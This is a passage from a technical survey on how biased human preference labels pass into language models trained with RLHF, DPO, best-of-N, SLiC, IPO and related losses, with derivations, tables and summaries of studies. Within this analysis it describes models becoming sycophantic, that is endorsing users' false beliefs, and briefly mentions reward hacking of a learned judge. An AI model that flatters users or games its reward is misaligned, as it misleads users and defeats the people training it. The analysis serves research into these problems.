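The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this happens during training. Each update raises the log-probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that a labeller decided on padding counts as much as one decided on accuracy. Later the weight shrinks for pairs that the implicit reward already ranks in the labelled order and grows for pairs that it ranks the other way.

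Suppose labellers compare two equally good answers 100 times, and the one with some trait, such as a confident tone, wins 60 times. Let $g$ be DPO's implicit reward for the answer with the trait minus its implicit reward for the other. Each of the 60 labels in favour of the trait widens this gap with strength $\sigma(-g)$, and each of the 40 labels against it narrows the gap with strength $\sigma(g)$. The two effects balance when $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, so $g = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. A reward model trained on the same labels reaches the same gap because its loss has the same form. In RLHF, the gap stays in the reward model until reinforcement learning changes the policy, whereas in DPO it is already β times a change in the policy's log-probabilities.

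### How much of the trait the policy acquires

To find out what a gap of this size does to the finished model, split the learned reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,t(y)$$

Here $q$ is the score that the answer would get from unbiased labels, $t$ is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the bonus that the biased labels attach to the trait. Treating the bias as a fixed bonus is a simplification. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives each answer with the trait an extra factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$. Adding up the probabilities of all answers with the trait, and dividing by the total for those without it, gives the odds of the trait:

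$$\text{odds under } \pi^* \;=\; \text{odds under } \pi_{\text{ref}} \;\times\; e^{b/\beta} \;\times\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{q/\beta} \mid t=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{q/\beta} \mid t=0\big]}$$

The last factor compares the quality of reference answers with and without the trait. If their quality is equal, this factor is 1 and training multiplies the odds of the trait by $\exp(b/\beta)$.

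Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's answers have the trait, so that the odds are 1 to 4, and the trait wins 60 per cent of equal-quality comparisons, so that $b$ is 0.405. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Answers with the trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 93.5% |

At β = 0.1, training on the choices of labellers who chose the trait only 60 per cent of the time produces a policy that shows it in almost every answer. Preference optimisation does not generally reproduce the rate at which people choose a trait. In this example, the policy would show the trait 60 per cent of the time only if β were about 0.23.

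The large shift at β = 0.1 correctly solves the problem the developer posed. Raising the trait's share from 20 to 93.5 per cent increases the average reward by about 0.30 points and adds a penalty of about 0.13, which is a net gain. With a weaker bias, where the trait won only 55 per cent of equal-quality pairs, its share would still rise from 20 to about 65 per cent.

These figures assume that the reward stays on the scale set by the Bradley-Terry fit. Halving all the rewards before reinforcement learning has the same effect as doubling β. RLHF and DPO runs with the same nominal β are therefore comparable only if nobody has rescaled the reward.

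Biased labels can make a trait more common even when it makes answers worse. If the trait lowers $q$ by 0.2 in every answer and β stays at 0.1, unbiased labels would reduce its share from 20 to about 3 per cent. With the biased labels, its share rises to about 66 per cent, which lowers the average quality of the answers. The odds of the trait are again 57.7 times what they would be with unbiased labels. As long as the bias acts as a fixed bonus $b$, this factor is $\exp(b/\beta)$, whatever the quality of the answers. At the optimum, RLHF and DPO therefore inherit the bias by the same amount, in the weak sense of "inherit" from the opening section.

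### When the bias is not a fixed bonus

Labellers may reward agreement on some questions and punish it on others, or tolerate subtle flattery but not the obvious kind. Shapira and colleagues derive results that hold for any reward function, including one learned from such labels. The formulas below use β as in the earlier sections, where a large value means weak optimisation; their β is the inverse.

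Let $g(x,y)$ measure how far an answer shows some behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Their main theorem gives the change in its average between the reference model and the best policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive if, among the reference model's own answers, those that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger exponential weights. For behaviour that is either present or absent, let $p$ be the share of reference answers that show it, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of answers with and without it. The change is then

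$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

In the example with β = 0.1, $p$ is 0.2, $m_1$ is 57.7, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is about 12.3. The formula gives 0.735, the rise from 20 to 93.5 per cent. Shapira and colleagues write about RLHF, not DPO, but the theorem concerns the best policy for a given reward, so it also applies to the reward implicit in DPO's optimum.

The effect fades when the starting model almost never, or almost always, shows the behaviour, because of the factor $p(1-p)$. How rare the behaviour must be for the effect to fade depends on β. With the same 60 per cent bias and β = 0.1, a trait in 1 per cent of reference answers would still rise to about 37 per cent, while one in 0.01 per cent would reach only about 0.6 per cent.

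When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself, divided by β. If a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the sign of this covariance depends only on whether responses with the behaviour have a higher or lower average reward than those without it. So even light optimisation increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

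Strong optimisation can make agreement less common even when agreeing answers have the higher average reward, because exponential weights depend more and more on a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example. To put numbers on it, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. Agreeing answers then average 1 and correcting answers 0.5. Under weak optimisation (β = 10), agreement becomes slightly more common. Under strong optimisation (β = 1), it becomes less common because the rare corrections that score 5 get so much weight. A bias in the average reward therefore does not guarantee that a heavily optimised policy will be more sycophantic than its starting point, though the policy can still be more sycophantic than the same labels would have made it without the bias.

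### From biased labels to a tilted reward

The theorems about optimisation take the reward as given, so Shapira and colleagues also ask when labels produce a reward that favours agreement. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their measure of label bias, $B(x)$, is the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model's own answers. The log-odds for a pair are positive if labellers choose the agreeing answer more than half the time.

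If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels correctly and data is unlimited, the mean reward gap equals $B(x)$, so a bias in the labels produces a bias of the same size in the reward.

If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the gap may be smaller than $B(x)$, but Shapira and colleagues limit the loss. Let ε be the average error in the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that both true and fitted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ. The mean reward gap is then at least

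$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is about 0.22. The bound therefore guarantees that some of a label bias of 0.405 remains, but it guarantees nothing about a bias of 0.1.

How often agreement wins does not reliably indicate the sign of $B(x)$. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins about 54 per cent of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the rare fawning answers lose almost every time. A developer who counted wins would conclude that the labels favoured sycophancy, although the average reward would slightly favour correction.

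Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. A labeller may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches it. The second reason would apply most often when people label answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice leads to more sycophantic models than using independent labellers. They do not test this.

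### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of reference answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

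With N = 4, selection makes the highest-scoring answers about four times as likely as before and a middling answer half as likely. The formula is exact for this procedure if no two answers tie, whereas the RLHF result describes an ideal that training only approaches.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Suppose answers are equal in quality and 20 per cent have the favoured trait. Best-of-4 then returns an answer with the trait whenever the sample contains one, which happens 59 per cent of the time. For best-of-16 the figure is 97 per cent. These figures are the same whether $b$ is 0.405 or 0.01, but under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a $b$ of 0.01 would raise the share only from 20 to about 22 per cent. Real answers differ in quality, so a small bonus changes which answer is selected only when the top scores are close. Even so, methods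 can respond by different amounts to the same biased reward.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise and adding that they think so but are really not sure. In others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the rest. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

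Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model did not reduce it. Because the correction scored higher on most prompts, the finding supports the view that learned rewards often favour a false belief, but not that they usually do.

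The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The method partly guaranteed this result, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The test still shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

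They also found that a version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version. This is weaker support for the mechanism because the study's reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. The share of prompts where they scored sycophancy higher therefore does not by itself predict a rise across the full set. The size of each reward gap and the model's initial behaviour also matter.

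Another weakness of the measurements, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not control for tone or length. An instruction to support the user probably produces a more encouraging tone as well as agreement, so some of the measured tilt may be a preference for style. They also note that commercial developers often use larger, private reward models. They derive a penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it, but they did not train a model with this penalty.

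### The objection that the equivalence is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the claim that DPO and RLHF share an objective. They argue that it depends on a hidden assumption: in every labelled pair, the best RLHF policy must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for the best policy shows when this is true. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other and taking logarithms gives

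$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The left side is positive only if the reward difference, divided by β, outweighs any preference for the rejected answer in the reference model. With a reward difference of 0.405 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by 57.7. If the preferred answer started out 1,000 times less probable, it would still be about 17 times less probable at the optimum.

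Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in a widely used dataset violate the assumption when the reference model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β is 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. Part of this spread probably comes from differences in length. A model writes an answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a particular long answer tends to be far less probable than a short one.

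Yang and colleagues argue that when the assumption fails, DPO improves the preferred answer's standing relative to the reference model but doesn't ensure that it becomes more likely than the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. The gradient also weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model, so training may stall before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one, and this failure isn't visible in the loss curve.

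This identifies a limit on what DPO achieves, but RLHF shares it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best RLHF policy also favours the rejected answer in these cases, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. They accept that the algebraic substitution behind DPO is valid even when their assumption fails, but deny that the two methods then have the same optimum.

Their proof takes the best RLHF policy, makes the preferred answer in one offending pair slightly more probable, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the labels in which the preferred answer wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers sometimes choose the other answer, and those labels also enter the loss. If the preferred answer wins 60 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.405. Widening the gap to 2 raises the loss to about 0.93.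 When both outcomes are counted at their true rates, DPO's optimum is still the best RLHF policy, whichever answer the reference model makes more probable.

The one-sided calculation describes a common situation in practice. Many datasets contain each pair only once, so no opposing label limits the gap. A sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering the DPO loss by widening the gap, whether or not the pair meets the condition of Yang and colleagues. Xia and colleagues point out that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO may overfit the labels and ignore the KL penalty. A reward model can overfit too, but if its scores remain finite, the separate KL penalty in RLHF still restrains the policy. A biased label that no other label contradicts could therefore have more influence under DPO than under RLHF.

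Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of a poor reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the dataset, then trained it with DPO on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the DPO models won between 15 and 17 per cent of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Models trained with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin in favour of the preferred answer, won between 24 and 28 per cent. This is good evidence that DPO's results depend on its starting point. It does not show that DPO differs from RLHF, because they trained no RLHF model from the same reference models.

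DPO is still subject to the biases of its labels. Even when the policy continues to favour the rejected answer, each update moves it towards the answer the labeller chose, whether the reasons for that choice were good or bad. In a short impact statement, Yang and colleagues warn that CPO may amplify biases in the training data because it enforces the labels more strongly. They extend the concern to DPO, RLHF and other preference-learning methods, whose effects all depend on the quality of the data. They don't prove or measure this, but it is consistent with the derivation, because a method that fits the labels more closely also fits their errors more closely.

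## SLiC and other loss functions trained on the same pairs

RLHF and DPO share an optimum because both fit the labels with the same logistic loss. The argument's second premise, that every method takes its training target from the labels, must also hold for methods that use other losses. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes a method without a reward model, says such methods have the advantage of not passing a reward model's biases on to the policy. They do avoid the errors that a reward model adds by generalising badly. But some of a reward model's biases come from its training labels, and a method trained on the same labels is exposed to those biases directly.

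### SLiC before human feedback

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) did not originally use human preferences. In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) wanted to fix a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. A summarisation dataset usually has one reference summary per document, so the model learns to make that summary probable but is not directly trained to compare alternatives. As a result, the summaries it makes more probable are not reliably better.

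To solve this, they had the fine-tuned model write several candidate summaries for each training document and measured how closely each one resembled the reference summary. They did this by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts over spans of one to eight tokens. They then continued training with a loss that made the more similar candidate more probable than the less similar one. Of the four losses they tried, a pairwise hinge loss worked best, improving the average score for word overlap with the references by 4.3 per cent, against about 3.5 per cent for the other three.

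Nobody compared two answers at any point, so any bias in the ranking came from the reference texts and the similarity measure. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues kept the hinge loss and replaced similarity with human preference. For a preferred answer $y_w$, a rejected answer $y_l$ and a target text $y_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

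The first term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the preferred answer has to be about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. Until then, the term pushes on both log-probabilities with constant strength, whatever the gap between them. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradients and shows that the loss stops pushing the rejected answer down once the pair meets the margin. DPO's push weakens as the gap widens but never stops.

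The first term also uses the policy's own probabilities, whereas DPO measures them relative to the reference model. If the fine-tuned model already makes the preferred answer five times as probable as the other, the hinge loss is zero and the label has no effect. DPO would still give that pair a starting weight of one half. If the preferred answer starts out 1,000 times less probable than the other, SLiC-HF has to raise its relative probability by a factor of about 2,700 to satisfy the margin.

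The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised training loss on a target text. It keeps the model close to its fine-tuned behaviour, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that this term and a KL penalty worked about equally well.

### Where the labels enter SLiC-HF

In the direct variant, $y_w$ is the summary a person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Zhao and colleagues used about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries written by several other models. Like DPO, this variant treats a summary that won because of its confident tone the same as one that won because of its accuracy.

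Sample-and-rank starts by training a judge on the labels, and Zhao and colleagues tried two designs. A reward model takes one summary and predicts the word "Good" or "Bad", with the probability of "Good" as the score. A ranking model takes two summaries and predicts which one a person would prefer. On held-out human comparisons, the reward model matched the human choice 71.3 per cent of the time and the ranking model 73.2 per cent. The ranking model then compares the eight candidates for each document in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons and yields seven training pairs.

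A tournament of this kind can strengthen a bias, because it records which summary won each match but not by how much. Suppose labellers choose a confident summary over an equally good cautious one 60 per cent of the time, and the ranking model learns this rate correctly. If it always picks the likelier winner, the confident summary wins every such match, and the new labels no longer show that labellers preferred the cautious one 40 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this effect. It would also arise if a developer trained DPO on pairs labelled the same way.

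Human preferences can shape the second term of the loss too, if its target text is the candidate that the ranking model placed highest. Zhao and colleagues tried both this target and the reference summaries from supervised fine-tuning, and the choice made little difference. The trained models beat the human-written references in 86.2 per cent of comparisons when the targets were reference summaries and 85.5 per cent when they were top-ranked candidates. The direct variant won 82.9 per cent, though its summaries kept getting longer as training went on. The ranking model judged all these comparisons, which probably favoured the policies it had helped to train.

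### Preference optimisation as classification

Predicting which of two answers a labeller chose is a classification problem, and *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares DPO and SLiC on that basis. DPO is logistic regression on the pairs, with the difference between the two implicit rewards as the predictor. SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a wide margin. It uses the same hinge loss, but applies it to raw probabilities instead of probabilities relative to the reference model.

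Liu and colleagues remove this difference with a loss they call hinge-norm:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO uses the same expression in square brackets, so only the shape of the loss now differs. The constant γ sets the margin at 1/γ in log-probability.

They combined three losses with three sources of pairs. The first source was the original human comparisons. The second was pairs of answers from the SFT model, labelled by a ranking model trained on those comparisons. The third was pairs produced by their own method, rejection-sampling optimisation (RSO), which chooses answers that resemble those of the best RLHF policy. RSO draws 64 candidates from the SFT model and keeps eight, accepting each candidate with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$,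 where $r$ is the candidate's learned reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The ranking model then labels pairs of the accepted answers.

RSO therefore uses the learned reward twice, to choose the candidates and to label them. In the earlier example, a trait that wins 60 per cent of equal-quality comparisons is worth 0.405 points of reward. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.5, so when the highest-scoring remaining candidate has the trait, an equally good candidate without it has only a 44 per cent chance of acceptance on that pass. This makes the trait over-represented before the ranking model labels anything.

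The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat the reference answers on a dialogue task, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge.

| Loss | Human pairs | SFT samples, ranked | RSO samples, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Hinge-norm | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Hinge on raw probabilities, as in SLiC | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |

Changing the source of the pairs made more difference than switching between the logistic and hinge-norm losses. When people judged the models, Liu and colleagues found no clear winner between those two losses. On a summarisation task, the model trained with the raw hinge loss on RSO pairs scored highest when judged by the ranking model that had labelled its training data, but lower than the models trained with the other two losses when judged by PaLM 2. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits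 flaws in a learned judge. These results measure overall quality, so they don't show how much of any particular trait each model acquired.

### IPO and the general family

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the probability that one answer beats another. Their objective, written here with β for the weight of the KL penalty, is

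$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here μ is whatever produced the answers labellers compared, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The log-odds rise without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so raising a win rate from 98 to 99 per cent increases Ψ more than raising it from 50 to 60 per cent.

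Azar and colleagues propose setting Ψ equal to the win rate itself, which has a maximum of 1. They call the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its loss for a labelled pair is the squared difference between the change in the log-probability ratio and a fixed target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

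If the gap overshoots the target, the loss reduces it. Over many labels, IPO scores each answer in proportion to its average win rate, the quantity the Borda count ranks by. In the earlier egg example, the short answer won 60 per cent of comparisons on average, the answer with the tip 70 per cent and the padded answer 20 per cent. IPO would therefore put the answer with the tip five times as far ahead of the padded answer as of the short one.

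Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO, SLiC and IPO in one family. Let $g$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. Each method minimises the average of some convex function $f(g)$:

- DPO uses the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-g})$.
- SLiC uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - g)$, with the supervised term left out and probabilities taken relative to the reference model.
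- IPO uses the squared loss, $(g - 1)^2$.

With the same β, this version of IPO has a target twice as large as the one Azar and colleagues use, but the two differ only in scale.

Tang and colleagues require $f$ to slope downwards at zero, so when training starts from the reference model, every label moves the policy towards the answer the labeller chose. They also prove that the equivalence between RLHF and DPO extends to the whole family, so the best policy under any of these losses is the best RLHF policy for a reward model trained with the same loss. Changing $f$ changes which reward function best fits the labels, but the labels remain the only source of information about which answer is better, as the second premise requires.

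### What each loss does with a 51, 60 or 90 per cent preference

Suppose labellers compare two equally good answers many times, and the one with some trait wins with probability $p$. Now let $g$ be the implicit reward of the answer with the trait minus that of the other. Leaving regularisation aside, the average loss is

$$p\,f(g) + (1-p)\,f(-g)$$

The logistic loss is again lowest at $g = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Setting the derivative of the squared loss to zero gives $g = 2p - 1$, which is twice the amount by which $p$ exceeds one half.

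The average hinge loss, by contrast, is lowest at exactly $g = 1$ whenever $p$ is above one half, however small the majority. Between $g = -1$ and $g = 1$, it is the straight line $1 - (2p-1)g$, which slopes downwards for any such $p$. Beyond $g = 1$, labels in favour of the trait contribute nothing, while the loss from labels against it keeps growing.

| Share of labels for the trait | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
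|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | 1 or more |

SLiC's hinge loss preserves the direction of a bias but not its strength. Labellers who favour a trait 51 per cent of the time produce the same gap as labellers who favour it 90 per cent of the time. Measured by this gap, SLiC makes a slight bias larger than DPO does and a severe bias smaller.

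DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss treat mild preferences alike, apart from a factor of two in how strongly they regularise. Tang and colleagues explain that, close to the reference model, any smooth loss in the family is approximately a squared loss, and its curvature determines the strength of regularisation. For small biases, DPO with a given β therefore acts like IPO with half that β.

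The result for the hinge loss follows from a classical theorem in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006). The paper studies convex losses as substitutes for the number of classification errors, which is hard to minimise directly. If a convex loss slopes downwards at zero, the prediction that minimises it has the same sign as $p - 1/2$. All three losses meet this condition, so all three favour the majority's choice. A table from ETH Zürich, *Population minimizers of different loss functions*, lists the same optima as above. It also shows that the logistic and squared losses yield estimates of the probability, whereas the hinge loss yields only the predicted class.

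The theorem covers each pair separately, but a policy has to give each answer a single score that works across all comparisons. In the egg example, the short answer beats the one with the tip 60 per cent of the time. If the developer draws pairs evenly from the three answers, the hinge loss is lowest when the short answer and the one with the tip have equal scores and the padded answer is one point behind. The logistic and squared losses put the answer with the tip first. None of the losses ranks the short answer above the one with the tip, as the majority did, because each also has to fit the other comparisons.

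Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, has no reference model. It applies the logistic loss to each answer's average log-probability per token and requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin. If that margin is 1 on the scale of the loss, a 60 per cent preference gives a gap of 0.73, compared with 0.41 without the margin. SimPO would therefore exaggerate a mild bias somewhat, but less than the hinge loss does.

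Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in the same year, learns from unpaired data, in which each answer is marked good or bad on its own (*AMaPO*, 2025). It scores answers against a baseline and uses an S-shaped loss that flattens at both ends. If the baseline stays fixed and good and bad marks have equal weight, raising an answer's score lowers the average loss whenever more than half its marks are good. The majority then determines only whether the score rises or falls, as with the hinge loss, but KTO has no margin at which to stop.

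### Pairs with a single label

These optima assume that the developer knows $p$, but when a dataset has only one label per pair, no opposing label limits the gap under DPO. A few more labels may not help. Azar and colleagues describe an answer that people truly prefer 80 per cent of the time but that wins every comparison in a small sample. With three labels for such a pair, all three would agree about half the time. When a pair's labels all agree and the model can fit each pair separately, the last row of the table applies, whatever the value of β.

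Azar and colleagues showed this in a toy problem with three possible answers and one label for each pair. DPO put almost all the probability on the answer that won both its comparisons, for every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more losses and found that the hinge loss also kept the policy from collapsing onto one answer. Both experiments illustrate the mathematics, but neither used a language model, so they do not show how severe the problem is in practice.

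A biased label therefore has a limited target under SLiC and IPO and an unlimited one under DPO, but the limited targets can still be large. In Azar and colleagues' version of IPO with β = 0.1, one label multiplies the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 150. Hinge-norm with γ = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, has a margin of 20, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 500 million. In a long answer this change is spread over many tokens, but it is still far larger than the factor of 58 that DPO would produce at β = 0.1 if its training labels reflected that the trait wins only 60 per cent of the time.

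DPO also widens the gap towards infinity slowly. At a gap of 5, its push has fallen to less than 1 per cent of full strength. If a pair could move independently of the others, widening its gap from 5 to 10 would take well over a hundred times as many updates as reaching 5. Developers usually stop training long before that.

RLHF is less exposed to the problem as long as its reward scores stay finite. Azar and colleagues argue that they do in practice because reward models underfit the labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) applies the idea to direct training by matching the policy's implicit rewards to those of an explicit reward model. If the reward model assigns 0.405 to a trait, the policy's target for that trait is also 0.405. This should prevent the policy from exaggerating the bias but would not remove it.

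DPO, IPO and the hinge part of SLiC depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the loss by widening that gap even as both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that the probability of preferred answers can even go to zero under DPO. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may or may not share the trait for which the answer was preferred. The second term of SLiC-HF offers some protection by directing probability towards a chosen text.

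### Shared parameters and regularisation

A language model can't adjust each pair separately, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Suppose there are 100 pairs of equally good answers to different prompts, each pair has one label, and the label favours the answer with the trait in 60 of them. A model that memorised every pair would widen 60 gaps in favour of the trait and 40 against it. If the model could distinguish the answers only by the trait, it would have to use one gap for all 100 pairs. Training it would then be the same problem as training on one pair with 100 labels, so the 60 per cent row of the table would apply.

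Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Most of what they apply to new prompts is learned from many pairs together, so the 40 labels against the trait limit how far DPO goes. That limit disappears when a trait predicts every label, as could happen in data like most of Olmo 3's, where the stronger of two models wrote every preferred answer. If that model's answers were always more confident, the DPO loss would keep rewarding a wider gap, while SLiC and IPO would stop rewarding it once the gap reached their targets.

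Regularisation also restores some of the information about preference strength that the hinge loss discards. The downward slope of the average hinge loss is $2p - 1$, which is 0.02 for a 51 per cent preference and 0.8 for a 90 per cent one. Without regularisation, both preferences have the same optimal gap, but a small penalty can keep the weaker one from reaching it. Suppose a penalty of $g^2/4$ discourages any change from the reference model. The gap that minimises the total loss is then 0.04 for a 51 per cent preference, 0.4 for a 60 per cent preference and 1 for a 90 per cent preference. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because weak preferences take longer to reach the margin. How closely SLiC matches the strength of a bias therefore depends on its regularisation and on how long training lasts.

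Tang and colleagues compared six losses from the family on summarisation, using labels from an 11-billion-parameter preference model that also served as the final judge. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. All six reached a similar best quality at a similar KL divergence from the reference model, but squared losses did so at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Comparing DPO, SLiC and IPO at the same β could therefore make one method look more prone to bias than another only because its policy had moved further from the reference model.

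## Length, formatting and confident tone under PPO, DPO and SLiC

The argument's third premise is that training in practice comes close enough to the target set by the labels for the labels' biases to appear in finished models. Length is a good first test because it is easy to count. In experiments with SLiC-HF, PPO and DPO, all three methods made answers longer, often by much more than the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers in the training data.

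### How much longer the answers become

Zhao and colleagues recorded the average length of summaries in their experiments on Reddit posts.

| Source of the summaries | Average words |
|---|---|
| Human references | 27.1 |
| SFT model, 770 million parameters | 23.6 |
| Same model, fine-tuned further on the summaries people preferred | 31.2 |
| Same model after SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 37.5 to 38.6 |
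| Same model after SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 |
| Earlier PPO model, six billion parameters | 33.0 |

The SFT model wrote shorter summaries than the human writers, while every version of SLiC-HF wrote longer ones. Imitating the preferred summaries raised the average only to 31.2 words, so SLiC-HF's summaries were probably much longer than the ones people had chosen. The direct variant's summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so its average of 41.0 words applies only to the point in training that the ranking model scored highest.

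The PPO model's summaries were 34 per cent longer than those of its own SFT model, which averaged 24.6 words. The increases for SLiC-HF were between 59 and 74 per cent. But the PPO model was about eight times as large and learned from a different reward model, so the difference may not be due to the training method.

To control for length, Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the human reference and compared raters' average scores within each group. The version of SLiC-HF that beat PPO 66 per cent of the time wrote 36.9 words on average, against 33.0 for PPO, and little of its lead remained after controlling for length. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73 per cent of the time and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) summary 5 per cent of the time, and they still preferred SLiC-HF to SFT at matched lengths.

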